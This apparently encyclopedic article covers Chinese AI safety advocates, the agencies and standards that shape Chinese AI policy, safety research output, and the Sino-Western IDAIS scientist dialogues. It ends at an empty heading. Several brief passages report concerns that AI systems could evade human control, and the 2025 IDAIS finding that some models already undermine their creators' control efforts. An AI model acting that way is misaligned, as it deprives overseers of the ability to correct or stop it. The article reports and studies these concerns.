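# AI Safety Advocates in China and Their Influence on Policy and Industry

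## What does "AI safety" mean in China, and who decides AI policy there?

AI safety advocates in China are scientists, policy scholars and institutes that publicly press for more research and firmer rules on the gravest risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They worry about catastrophic misuse, such as help with a biological weapon, and about loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The group is small, and most members work inside or close to the state, in universities, state-backed laboratories and government advisory committees. Observers disagree about how much they have changed what the Chinese government and Chinese companies do. Their influence is hard to judge partly because Chinese officials use one word for several different aims, and because outsiders easily confuse the different kinds of documents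 officials publish, which range from speeches to enforceable rules.

### One word, four meanings

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and in AI policy it can refer to at least four things. Frontier AI safety means preventing catastrophic misuse and loss of control, which is roughly what "AI safety" means in San Francisco or London. Cybersecurity means protecting models, code and data from intruders, for instance by checking a model for hidden backdoors. Content security means keeping politically or socially forbidden material out of AI output. National security, the broadest of the four, covers regime stability, military power and dependence on foreign chips.

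Chinese officials often group different kinds of AI risk together. In September 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, published an article by an official named Chen. This was probably State Security Minister Chen Yixin; ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) covered his call for stronger AI security the same week. According to ABC Color's *China pide crear "barrera de seguridad" para la IA ante avances locales* (2026), the risks Chen listed included false content, cyberattacks, data leaks, manipulation of public opinion and autonomous weapons.

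Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security", and their choices differ. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, used "Safety" in the English title of its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, a voluntary document from 2024. A 2025 standard from the same committee has "security" in the English title its drafters gave it. Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used "safety" instead because they judged that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), an English version of a Chinese think tank's white paper, uses "security" in a passage about Asimov's laws of robotics, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

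Whether a translator chooses "safe" or "secure" can change what a policy appears to mean. In 2018 Xi Jinping used a phrase that Chinese leaders have repeated for years, telling the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that China should "ensure that artificial intelligence is safe, reliable and controllable" (translated in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025). With "safe", Xi seems to be asking engineers to make sure that AI systems do what people tell them. If the word is translated as "secure", he seems to want technology that China owns and the state can govern, which a domestic chip programme would partly provide. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) favours the "secure" reading for earlier uses of the phrase, because the context pointed to national security and sovereign control. In the State Council's 2017 AI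 plan, excerpted in *China's Plan to Lead in AI*, "safe and controllable" appears alongside different concerns, about jobs in the short run and social ethics in the long run.

More recent speakers have used the same words to mean frontier safety. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, used "safe, reliable and controllable" in a commentary reported by China Daily to mean protection against runaway risks to human survival. In October 2026, a commerce ministry spokesperson defended proposed export controls on advanced AI as a way to guarantee its "safety/security and controllability". According to Denar.mk's *Кина планира ограничувања за извозот на технологии за вештачка интелигенција*, which cites Bloomberg, the spokesperson's reasons included the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure and the need to keep AI under human control. The restrictions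 would also give Beijing more control over a strategic industry.

The phrase AI *anquan* is weak evidence of what a speaker means, so readers have to go by context. When Party leaders called in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, they placed the clause near food and drug safety, disaster relief and biosecurity, and dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. Sheehan infers that they meant large-scale threats to public safety. That seems right, though an official explainer covered employment, privacy and international norms but not loss of control.

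### The China Media Project's objection

The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, thinks Western observers read too much of their own meaning into such texts. In a 2025 article, its researcher Alex Colville disagreed with Sheehan, Sheehan's colleague Scott Singer, and Jack Clark of the American developer Anthropic, who all thought Chinese and Western views of AI safety were converging. Their evidence included safety commitments that major Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. Colville replied that ten of the 17 signatories had also helped write a government standard in which "safety" includes political censorship.

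That standard is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It lists 31 risks. The first eight are breaches of "socialist core values", starting with incitement to subvert state power and including separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. The others are discrimination, commercial violations, harm to individuals' rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, update it monthly, and show that at least 90 percent of sampled outputs contain none of the 31 risks. The developer must also keep two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model must refuse and one of questions it must not refuse. The latter covers China's political system and history, so a chatbot that refuses all political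 questions also fails.

None of the 31 items mentions loss of control or help with building weapons. The text therefore supports Colville's view of the state's priorities for public chatbots. CSET, in its summary of the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, also concluded that the main purpose was to prevent content the Party objects to. Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek returned boilerplate about the government's care for ethnic cultures. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes and added praise for official policy. Colville used only a handful of prompts, but the answers are what one would expect given the standard.

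He overstates his case in places. His most startling examples, such as treating human rights advocacy as a threat to state power, come from a commercial set of sample questions that one of the drafting bodies helped write, and do not appear in the standard. The standard also applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion, so its focus on content is unsurprising.

The two camps disagree less about the history than their argument suggests. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) accept that "AI safety" in China was largely about content control before late 2022, but add that senior academics have since brought catastrophic risks into the discussion. The regulator seems to have widened its list of risks without dropping any. TC260's September 2025 guide to emergency response, as described in Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, puts serious breaches of socialist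 core values and large data leaks in the same class of reportable incident.

### Who makes the policy

The Communist Party stands above the government. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan's mid-2026 map of the bureaucracy, locates real power in the Party, which works through direct reporting lines or Party committees inside state bodies. Top leaders set the direction and approve major steps, and the State Council, China's cabinet, issues the big development plans. Qiao-Franco and van Beek find that neither Xi nor the Party leadership seems to intervene in the specifics of AI rules. Almost all of those specifics come from a lower tier made up of the ministries, the planning commission and the CAC.

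The CAC is the most important body for binding rules. It has led the regulation of recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labelling of AI-generated content, and it runs the compulsory registration and testing of models before release. It is also the office of a Party commission on cyberspace, which Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs. The China Media Project instead places it directly under the Party's propaganda department, but on both accounts it is a Party body concerned mainly with online content. TC260, which Sheehan counts among the CAC's subordinate organisations, writes the technical standards that specify how companies should comply. Sheehan expects its new working group on AI safety/security, WG9, to become important in how the party-state handles frontier risks.

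The other main bodies come at AI from different directions:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) looks after industrial uses of AI and co-signs the CAC's rules. Much of its technical work falls to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank and testing body.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) probably wrote most of the 2017 AI plan, and its expert committee drew up early ethical principles. Since a reorganisation in 2023 it has served as the office of a Party commission on science and technology, advising leaders on where the technology is heading and funding research.
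- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across the ministries. Leaders gave it this job after ChatGPT appeared and never announced it.

The order in which agencies sign a regulation gives outsiders a clue to their rank, and Singer and Sheehan treat it as a measure of influence. The NDRC signed the 2023 rules for generative AI second, after the CAC and ahead of five other bodies. Other ministries join in when a rule concerns their work. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the commerce ministry and MOST jointly issued the export controls of October 2026, with a month for public comment before the catalogue becomes final.

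### Which documents bind anyone

A sentence about human control of AI has very different weight in a speech and in a regulation.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | Xi or another senior leader | Sets direction and vocabulary | Xi to the Politburo, 2018 |
| Party decision | Central Committee | Commits officials to a goal, puts no direct duty on companies | Call for AI safety oversight, July 2024 |
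| National plan | State Council | States ambitions, leaves the means to ministries | AI development plan, 2017 |
| Law | National People's Congress or its standing committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law, revised in October 2025 to add an article on AI |
| Regulation | CAC and co-signing ministries | Binding, with penalties | Generative AI measures, 2023 |
| Mandatory standard | Ministries and standards authorities | Binding technical requirements | MIIT's draft on humanoid robot ethics |
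| Voluntary standard or framework | Mostly TC260 | No legal duty in itself | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 |

Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe the State Council's strategies as "wish lists", which is a good reason not to quote them as policy in force. Mandatory standards remain rare in this field. The draft standard for humanoid robots would stop them from encouraging emotional dependency. It would be the first mandatory national standard on robot ethics, according to HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*.

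The line between voluntary and binding rules is less clear than the table suggests. The 2025 generative AI standard carries the prefix GB/T, which marks it as recommended. But its drafters wrote it to support the CAC's filing system, and a company cannot legally launch a public chatbot in China without filing, so ignoring the standard would be unwise. CSET's editors doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter clauses, given how fast and fiercely Chinese developers compete. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control much more fully, is not tied to a comparable legal requirement. Enforcement has followed the same pattern, with local penalties up to 2025 mostly concerning content management and failures to file, according to Mondaq.

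China has no comprehensive AI law. The State Council included a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but economic worries then delayed it. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), said the commission was speeding up AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of a model, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn*.

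### Why professors often count for more than executives

Company executives dominate much of the debate on AI policy in the United States. Sheehan argues that Chinese business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate, and that academics fill the advisory bodies instead. MOST's expert committee on AI governance, for example, draws on CAICT, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University. Officials need these experts because the subject is new and technical. Chinese executives are probably also still reluctant to argue publicly with regulators because they remember the period from 2020 to 2022, when the authorities halted the stock market listing of the financial firm Ant Group at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion.

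Besides sitting on committees, advisers can influence policy in several ways. Ministries commission research reports from universities. Scholars send recommendations upward, hoping for a *pishi* (批示), a senior official's written comment, which can turn a memo into an instruction. Legal scholars have published two complete drafts of an AI law, though Qiao-Franco and van Beek note that earlier expert drafts in similar fields had vastly different outcomes.

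The best-documented case of experts changing a binding rule is from April 2023, when the CAC proposed that generative AI developers guarantee the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data and outputs, which no developer could have done. Scholars held roundtables and published specific amendments, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly for similar changes. The final rules in July included many of the experts' suggestions. This shows that advisers can influence rules, but here they got looser ones, and safety advocates mostly want tighter ones. It also shows that companies can influence policy, though less publicly. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek are all among the drafting organisations of the 2025 standard.

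Advocacy is narrower in China than in Washington or Brussels. Street protest, lawsuits against ministries and open attacks on the leadership's priorities are not realistic options, so people who want more attention to AI risk sit on committees, draft standards, speak at state-backed conferences and write for official outlets. *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (Cowhig, 2026) translates one such article by Professor Zou Zugeng, which ran in *Guangming Daily*, a Party newspaper for intellectuals, and was reprinted in the Party's ideological journal *Qiushi*.

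This makes influence hard to trace. Outsiders can see what scholars publish and what officials adopt, but rarely the memos and meetings in between. If the wording matches, the scholar may have persuaded the official or may have borrowed the official's wording.

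## Who argues for AI safety in China, and how large is the group?

Foreign readers who follow frontier AI safety in China hear mostly from the same eight people. Seven hold senior posts at universities or state-backed research institutes, and the eighth, Brian Tse, runs his own small organisation. The wider research field was producing perhaps 50 to 60 papers a month by mid-2026, mostly at universities.

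### Three voices at Tsinghua

Three of the eight work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* identifies Tsinghua as a top producer of safety research and the organisational hub of the national safety network launched in 2025. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, in 2000, heads Tsinghua's College of AI. Xue Lan, a policy scholar, leads the university's institute for international AI governance and chairs the science ministry's expert committee on the subject. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, runs an institute for industrial AI research.

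In 2023 all three co-wrote *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* with Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others. The paper warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. It called on companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and governance.

Zhang has also backed a lower minimum. According to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (spring 2024), he, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, and Zhang Hongjiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), all wanted companies to reserve a minimum share of staff or money for safety. Their proposed minimums were between 10 and 20 percent. A spending minimum is one of the few demands from this group that anyone could later check.

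The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Yao, Xue and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying as policy entrepreneurs with government ties. That seems fair, particularly for Xue, given his post on the ministry's committee.

### Gao Wen, Huang Tiejun and the 2021 paper

Gao Wen has had more direct contact with the top leadership than most AI safety advocates in China. He lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018, at the session where Xi asked for AI that was "safe, reliable and controllable". In 2021, he, Huang Tiejun and five other researchers published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

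The authors argued that self-improving AI could lead to catastrophe. A general system might learn to improve itself, its abilities could grow beyond what its makers understood, and if its aims then diverged from theirs, people might be unable to stop it. They named three sources of danger: models nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness", which seems to mean that a system might develop goals of its own and evade control. Much of this comes from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. They proposed understanding the systems better, aligning them with human values, and standardising how developers design and train them.

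The paper was one of the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of AGI, but Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a close reading of several scientists' Chinese-language statements, finds it meandering and in places confused. The paper proposes that AGI should develop human-like consciousness so that people can interpret it, but elsewhere treats consciousness as what makes AGI dangerous. It presents evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to instil human values, but says a paragraph later that this would be extremely difficult and that only emulating a whole brain would work. The paper is evidence that senior scientists had taken up the problem by 2021, but weaker evidence that they had made progress on it.

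Gao took the argument to a political audience in November and December 2023, in two articles for newspapers run by the Central Party School and the Party's Publicity Department. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that he raised the possibility that AGI could lead to human extinction and called for alignment. In 2024, however, he described AGI as still distant. The two positions are compatible, but an official who heard both would have little reason to act quickly.

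Huang has thought about the subject for longer. He chairs BAAI, a nonprofit laboratory that was among the first in China to build large language models. In a 2015 article, he argued that a machine "superbrain" could in principle match or surpass the human brain, and hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people. He acknowledged that he might be too optimistic, writing that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen." His forecast for AGI has stayed near 2045 since then.

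His practical advice has been less consistent. Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which asked labs to pause training models larger than GPT-4 for six months. In a mid-2025 interview he credited the letter with holding back GPT-5, which is implausible given how many other models OpenAI released in between. In the same interview he rejected slowing down, saying that one should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. He has also called for putting as much into managing risks as into development, though he doubted that anyone would. BAAI has not produced much safety research, as Logogram points out.

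### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree line

Zhou Bowen came to the subject later and has committed more resources to it. He spent over a decade at IBM in the United States, led AI at the e-commerce company JD.com, and now directs Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that builds models and studies their dangers. In a speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in 2024, he proposed the "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should advance together, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees. He argues that capability is well ahead. METR, an American group that evaluates AI systems, had published a similar graph shortly before, which may have influenced him.

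The idea is memorable but hard to apply, because nobody has a common unit for safety and capability. Zhou and his colleagues tried to make it more concrete with a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI". On the bottom rung, training makes a model behave roughly as its developers want. On the middle rung, people can intervene in the model's actions and correct them. On the top rung, the model examines its own reasoning and refines its understanding of human values. Logogram objects that some of the ladder's techniques, such as reading a model's internal mechanisms, are still research goals rather than usable tools, and that the ladder gives no detailed plan for making AGI safe.

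Zhou also wants developers to build safety in from the start, which he describes as moving from making AI safe to making safe AI. His laboratory's main example is a model called SafeWork-R1, but its training is not obviously different from that of other companies' reasoning models. The laboratory's testing work is stronger. Its SALAD-Bench has more than 200 questions on topics such as biological and chemical harm, cyberattacks and psychological manipulation. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* still classes the laboratory as an institution whose stated focus is supporting the Chinese AI industry and making technical breakthroughs, rather than safety.

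Zhou now chairs WG9, TC260's new working group. At its first meeting, in March 2026, he asked members to work on "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

### Zeng Yi and Brian Tse

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, has made some of the starkest public statements. He told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term, and that nobody had yet given a superintelligence a practical reason to protect people. In his view, current systems only seem intelligent and understand nothing, so the near-term danger comes from their ability to exploit human weaknesses. He wanted people to keep control over nuclear weapons in particular.

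Zeng leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which the city government backed in September 2024. The institute is not on the national network's initial member list, although Zeng's employer, the Institute of Automation, is. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* calls the omission notable but does not explain it. The advocates evidently do not form a single organised group.

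Tse has no state post. He founded and runs Concordia AI, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* describes as a Beijing-based social enterprise. He handed out Concordia's first report on China at Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. That same year, Concordia co-hosted a day of talks on safety and alignment at BAAI's conference. It also organised what it describes as China's first fellowship on the subject, and holds an expert post in a government-backed industry alliance. Concordia says Zhou, Xue and Bengio were among the speakers at its WAIC forum in July 2026. Tse's influence comes from bringing such people together and from publishing information that foreigners cannot easily get elsewhere.

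### Where they disagree

The advocates agree that people must stay in control of AI but differ on when that becomes difficult. Gao and Huang associate the danger mainly with AGI, which Huang estimates is decades away. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China and a dean at Tsinghua, thinks the danger is already here. He said in 2022 that people had lost control of machines "while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", though they had expected this to happen once machines rivalled them. He was referring to neural networks that fail in ways nobody can predict or explain.

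Zhang Bo also doubts that full control is possible. He thinks machines need some freedom and initiative to become intelligent, so developers cannot make them both highly intelligent and completely obedient. Most Chinese safety researchers put more trust in clear rules and reliable compliance. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, wants to give AGI its own value system, which he calls a "heart". He argued for this before members of the country's top political advisory body and also warned them about loss of control.

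Few of these advocates now call for a halt to AI development. Huang once supported a pause but now argues for shields, and Zhou's 45-degree line allows capability to keep rising as long as safety keeps up. Lawyers sometimes propose firmer measures. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* covered a legal scholar who wants a power to pause AI development.

Chinese scientists who play down the concern tend to dispute only parts of it. In 2022, Zhang Bo himself dismissed the risk that people would misuse AI to make weapons, and worried about deepfake fraud instead. A report from a major state-affiliated think tank, summarised by Concordia AI, acknowledged that AGI could escape control but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. This position may be harder for advocates to answer than outright denial, because it accepts that AGI could escape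 control and disagrees only about when, and the advocates' own forecasts partly support it.

### Counting papers

Almost every figure for the size of the field comes from Concordia, which also campaigns for the field to grow. It publishes its database and method, so outsiders can check the count. It counts papers to which Chinese authors contributed substantially and that deal with large models or with AI models for scientific research. Topics include alignment, resistance to attack, tests for dangerous capabilities, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

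In these figures, "frontier safety papers" include studies of whether models seek power, but also work on watermarking and deepfake detection, which has little to do with catastrophe. The definition excludes work on smaller models, even when it bears on safety, and so leaves out a lot of interpretability research.

The figures for the year to mid-2025 come from ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* (2025), an article on Concordia's report for that year. The latest figures come from The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, in which the podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, describes his July 2026 trip.

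| Period | Papers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months from April 2023 | 6 | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| Six months to spring 2024 | nearly 15 | *The State of AI Safety in China* |
| Year to mid-2025 | 26, up from 11 a year earlier | ZDNet Korea |
| Mid-2026 | 50 to 60 | The Cognitive Revolution |

Monthly output of papers has clearly risen, but the figures for the increase match only roughly. Labenz describes a more than tenfold rise from "a couple" of papers a month in 2023, but Concordia's figure for that year was six, which makes the rise eight- to tenfold. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports Concordia's finding that monthly output grew by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. From a base of 26, that would be about 42 papers. To reach 50 or more by April, output in June 2025 must have been above 30, which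 is possible in a field growing this fast.

Safety papers are a tiny share of Chinese AI research. Stanford's AI Index counted about 242,000 AI publications worldwide in 2023, 23 percent of them from China, or around 4,700 a month. Fifty-five safety papers a month would be a little over 1 percent of that. The comparison is crude, because the years differ and Concordia counts preprints, but only very different figures would change the conclusion. Labenz estimates that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce anywhere from 50 to a few hundred safety papers a month. If he is right, China produces several times fewer, and safety research is a small field in both places.

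Concordia also counts research groups. It lists a group as "key" if one of its researchers is among the last two or three names on at least three papers, since those names usually belong to the people who guided the work. Eleven groups met that test in spring 2024. They included Microsoft Research Asia and a ByteDance team whose safety researchers were based in the United States, so not all of them were Chinese in a strict sense. According to a ZDNet Korea headline, the number of groups then tripled, which would put it above 30 by mid-2025. The work is still fairly concentrated, and Shanghai AI Laboratory alone accounts for about one paper in ten.

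### Money and careers

Non-state funding for this work is very scarce. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that this scarcity limits the field more than any lack of concern does. Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, and one or two of them could finance a good deal of safety research, but none has done so on a significant scale. The article estimates that Western philanthropists give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, but includes no comparable figure for China.

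Part of the reason is how charity works in China. Chinese charities took in about $21 billion in 2023, 77 percent of it from companies, compared with $557 billion in the United States. The Charity Law of 2016 puts charitable work under the Party's leadership, and donors favour causes the state already approves of, above all health and education. An American foundation that wanted to pay for safety research in Beijing could not simply send a grant. A law on overseas NGOs from the same year requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or find an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the arrangement.

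Limited funding leaves few careers in AI safety in China. ChinaTalk found that graduates can look for an underfunded doctoral place or one of a handful of jobs, and that many talented people treat the subject as a hobby. In London or San Francisco, they could join a small nonprofit and spend years on an idea that no government or company yet cares about. Labenz likewise found no Chinese counterpart to the American nonprofit sector and thinks universities have taken its place. This gives the research academic respectability, but researchers must also satisfy their departments and earn promotions.

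Shanghai and Beijing each set up a municipal AI safety institute in 2024. At the end of that year, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the Shanghai institute had shown no sign of activity since its launch. In July 2026 Tsinghua's College of AI opened a safety hub. Labenz, who attended the opening, heard speakers name as their models Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, two shared workplaces for safety researchers. The speakers counted roughly 16 such hubs worldwide and hoped to join the top tier, sending students abroad and bringing in foreign researchers. Labenz found no English-language coverage of the event.

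### Do they mean it?

The evidence is against the suspicion, held by some American commentators, that Chinese talk of AI risk is meant to deceive foreigners. A campaign to deceive Washington would presumably use English, but most of the statements by Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo that Logogram collected are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches that were given only to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad.

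Status is a more plausible motive. Logogram thinks some experts may speak or publish on safety partly to be seen as among the world's far-sighted scientists, and suspects this most of those who took up the subject recently and say little of substance about it. Commercial motives also exist. Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, though he was already complaining about uncontrollable neural networks before ChatGPT made the subject popular.

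Statements from before 2023 therefore deserve more weight than later ones. Huang had little to gain from writing about superintelligence in 2015. By July 2026, Xi was telling WAIC that AI must always remain under human control, and a professor who repeated this took no risk and might win an invitation. How people use their resources is a better test than what they say. Zhou does reasonably well on this test, since his laboratory does some of the best work in China on dangerous capabilities. Huang does worse because BAAI has built few of the shields he talks about, though he may sincerely believe in them.

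Junior researchers, by contrast, have incentives to avoid safety work. If the field offers few jobs and little money, a student's choice to enter it suggests either real interest or a supervisor with a grant. But researchers can write safety papers without believing that AI will cause a catastrophe. When Labenz asked a professor who had published extensively on safety whether colleagues compared their estimates of the probability of doom over lunch, the professor said they did not and asked whether Americans really did. He found *AI 2027*, a widely read American scenario about runaway AI, "too political". Many Chinese safety researchers may study deception or jailbreaks simply because they find the technical problems interesting, which does not make their results less useful.

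### A minority with good connections

Gao and Zheng Nanning have both briefed the Politburo on AI and warned of loss of control. Zheng gave his warning around WAIC in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Several of the people in China with these worries were already eminent when they took up the subject, whereas their Western counterparts have often had to gain influence from outside the establishment.

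Worry about losing control of AI may not be unusual in China. In a March 2024 poll by The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, 63 percent of respondents agreed that continued AI development might lead to loss of control. But more than two-thirds of respondents were under 35 and the question did not define "loss of control", so the poll is weak evidence of opinion in the country as a whole. Signs of public enthusiasm for AI also call for caution because, as Lawfare argues, Chinese people form their views of AI in an information environment that is not open.

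The advocates are most clearly outnumbered in the organizations that build AI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese laboratories as treating safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority. Even the advocates' own institutions have other main purposes. BAAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory both train large models, and safety work at both competes for staff and computing power with efforts to make those models more capable.

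## How did international AI safety ideas reach China?

Chinese scientists brought most of these ideas to China. They read Western researchers' work on advanced AI, invited some of those researchers to Beijing, and signed joint papers and statements with them. Several of these Chinese scientists also advise the government. Diplomats and technology journalists carried similar arguments to officials and the wider public. Most of the evidence is guest lists, signatures and page views, which can show that an idea reached China but only occasionally that anyone there acted on it.

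### Joint papers and statements in 2023

Exchanges picked up quickly after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In June 2023 Huang Tiejun's laboratory, BAAI, held a full-day forum on frontier AI safety. Sheehan records that some of China's most prominent computer scientists discussed the subject there with Western colleagues. BAAI held another safety forum in 2024. Foreign speakers at these events included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who studies how to keep AI under human control, and Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. IAPS thinks promoting international cooperation is probably BAAI's most significant contribution to AI safety.

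Some Chinese scientists also signed appeals that Western groups had drafted. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Zeng Yi signed both this statement and the open letter calling for a pause, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American research institute. Signing takes little effort, but Zeng made much the same argument to the UN Security Council that July, so he had evidently adopted it as his own.

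Besides the spending target, the paper that Yao, Xue and Zhang Ya-Qin wrote with Bengio and Hinton in October 2023 called for governments to make companies legally liable for harms from frontier AI that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented (Carrier Management, 2023). *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a later version published in May 2024 shortly before the AI summit in Seoul, called for governments to set up expert oversight bodies that could act fast, with far more money than almost any current plan provided. For comparison, the US AI Safety Institute had an annual budget of $10 million, while the Food and Drug Administration had $6.7 billion (University of Oxford, 2024).

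In China, the paper's list of authors probably mattered more than its details. Xue, whom officials already consulted on AI governance, had put his name to its warning, quoted by Sheehan, that unchecked AI could end in "the marginalization or extinction of humanity".

### Five meetings of scientists

With Bengio and Russell, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the most sustained exchange of this kind. At each dialogue, senior scientists from China and the West meet for a few days and agree on a statement. According to the organisers' own account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the Safe AI Forum runs the series and takes no money from corporate AI labs.

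The first meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. The participants, including Zeng and Zhang Hongjiang, hoped to inform talks between governments, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a release from Russell's research centre, CHAI. In a statement dated 31 October, the day before the Bletchley summit opened, IDAIS (2023) called for compulsory registration of advanced models, third-party audits, procedures for immediately shutting down unsafe systems, and more spending on safety research.

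The second meeting moved to Beijing in March 2024, with BAAI as co-host. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counted 24 signatories to the meeting's statement, including Fu Ying, Xue and BAAI's leaders. The chief executives of Zhipu and RealAI and ByteDance's head of research also signed, so the statement had some support inside Chinese companies. On the second day the scientists presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reported that the officials "expressed enthusiasm", but did not name them. A press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* called the officials' presence a sign of "tacit official endorsement". That may be right, but the organisers' report of polite enthusiasm at a private meeting is weak evidence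 of endorsement.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice that September, asked states to keep work on AI safety separate from their competition over AI capabilities. It proposed a more detailed regulatory scheme than the Beijing statement. Before deploying a model above certain capability thresholds, a developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check it. National authorities would agree on how to report incidents and respond to emergencies. Researchers would develop ways for states to verify one another's claims, for example through audit trails in software or mechanisms on AI chips. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, was among the signatories.

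In July 2025, Hinton travelled to Shanghai for the fourth meeting, which Zhou Bowen's laboratory co-hosted. The scientists discussed deception by AI systems and concluded that some models already had the ability and propensity to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They wanted governments to require safety evaluations before release and monitoring afterwards. After the meeting, they again met senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists two people from CAICT among the signatories. Their signatures are better evidence of the ideas' reach than another professor's would be, because CAICT is the industry ministry's testing body.

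By the fifth meeting, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, the scientists' most urgent worry was what people could do with existing systems. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their statement in Chinese and English. The scientists forecast that, on current trends, groups and individuals with minimal capacity would gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They therefore called for governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact, on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. They considered delays particularly important for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. They also called for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, and for developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data of open-weight models.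 These demands would heavily affect Chinese companies, which release many of the leading open-weight models.

The contacts continue between meetings. In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum's chief executive, Fynn Heide, took a delegation to Yao's College of AI, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

### What the Beijing red lines forbid

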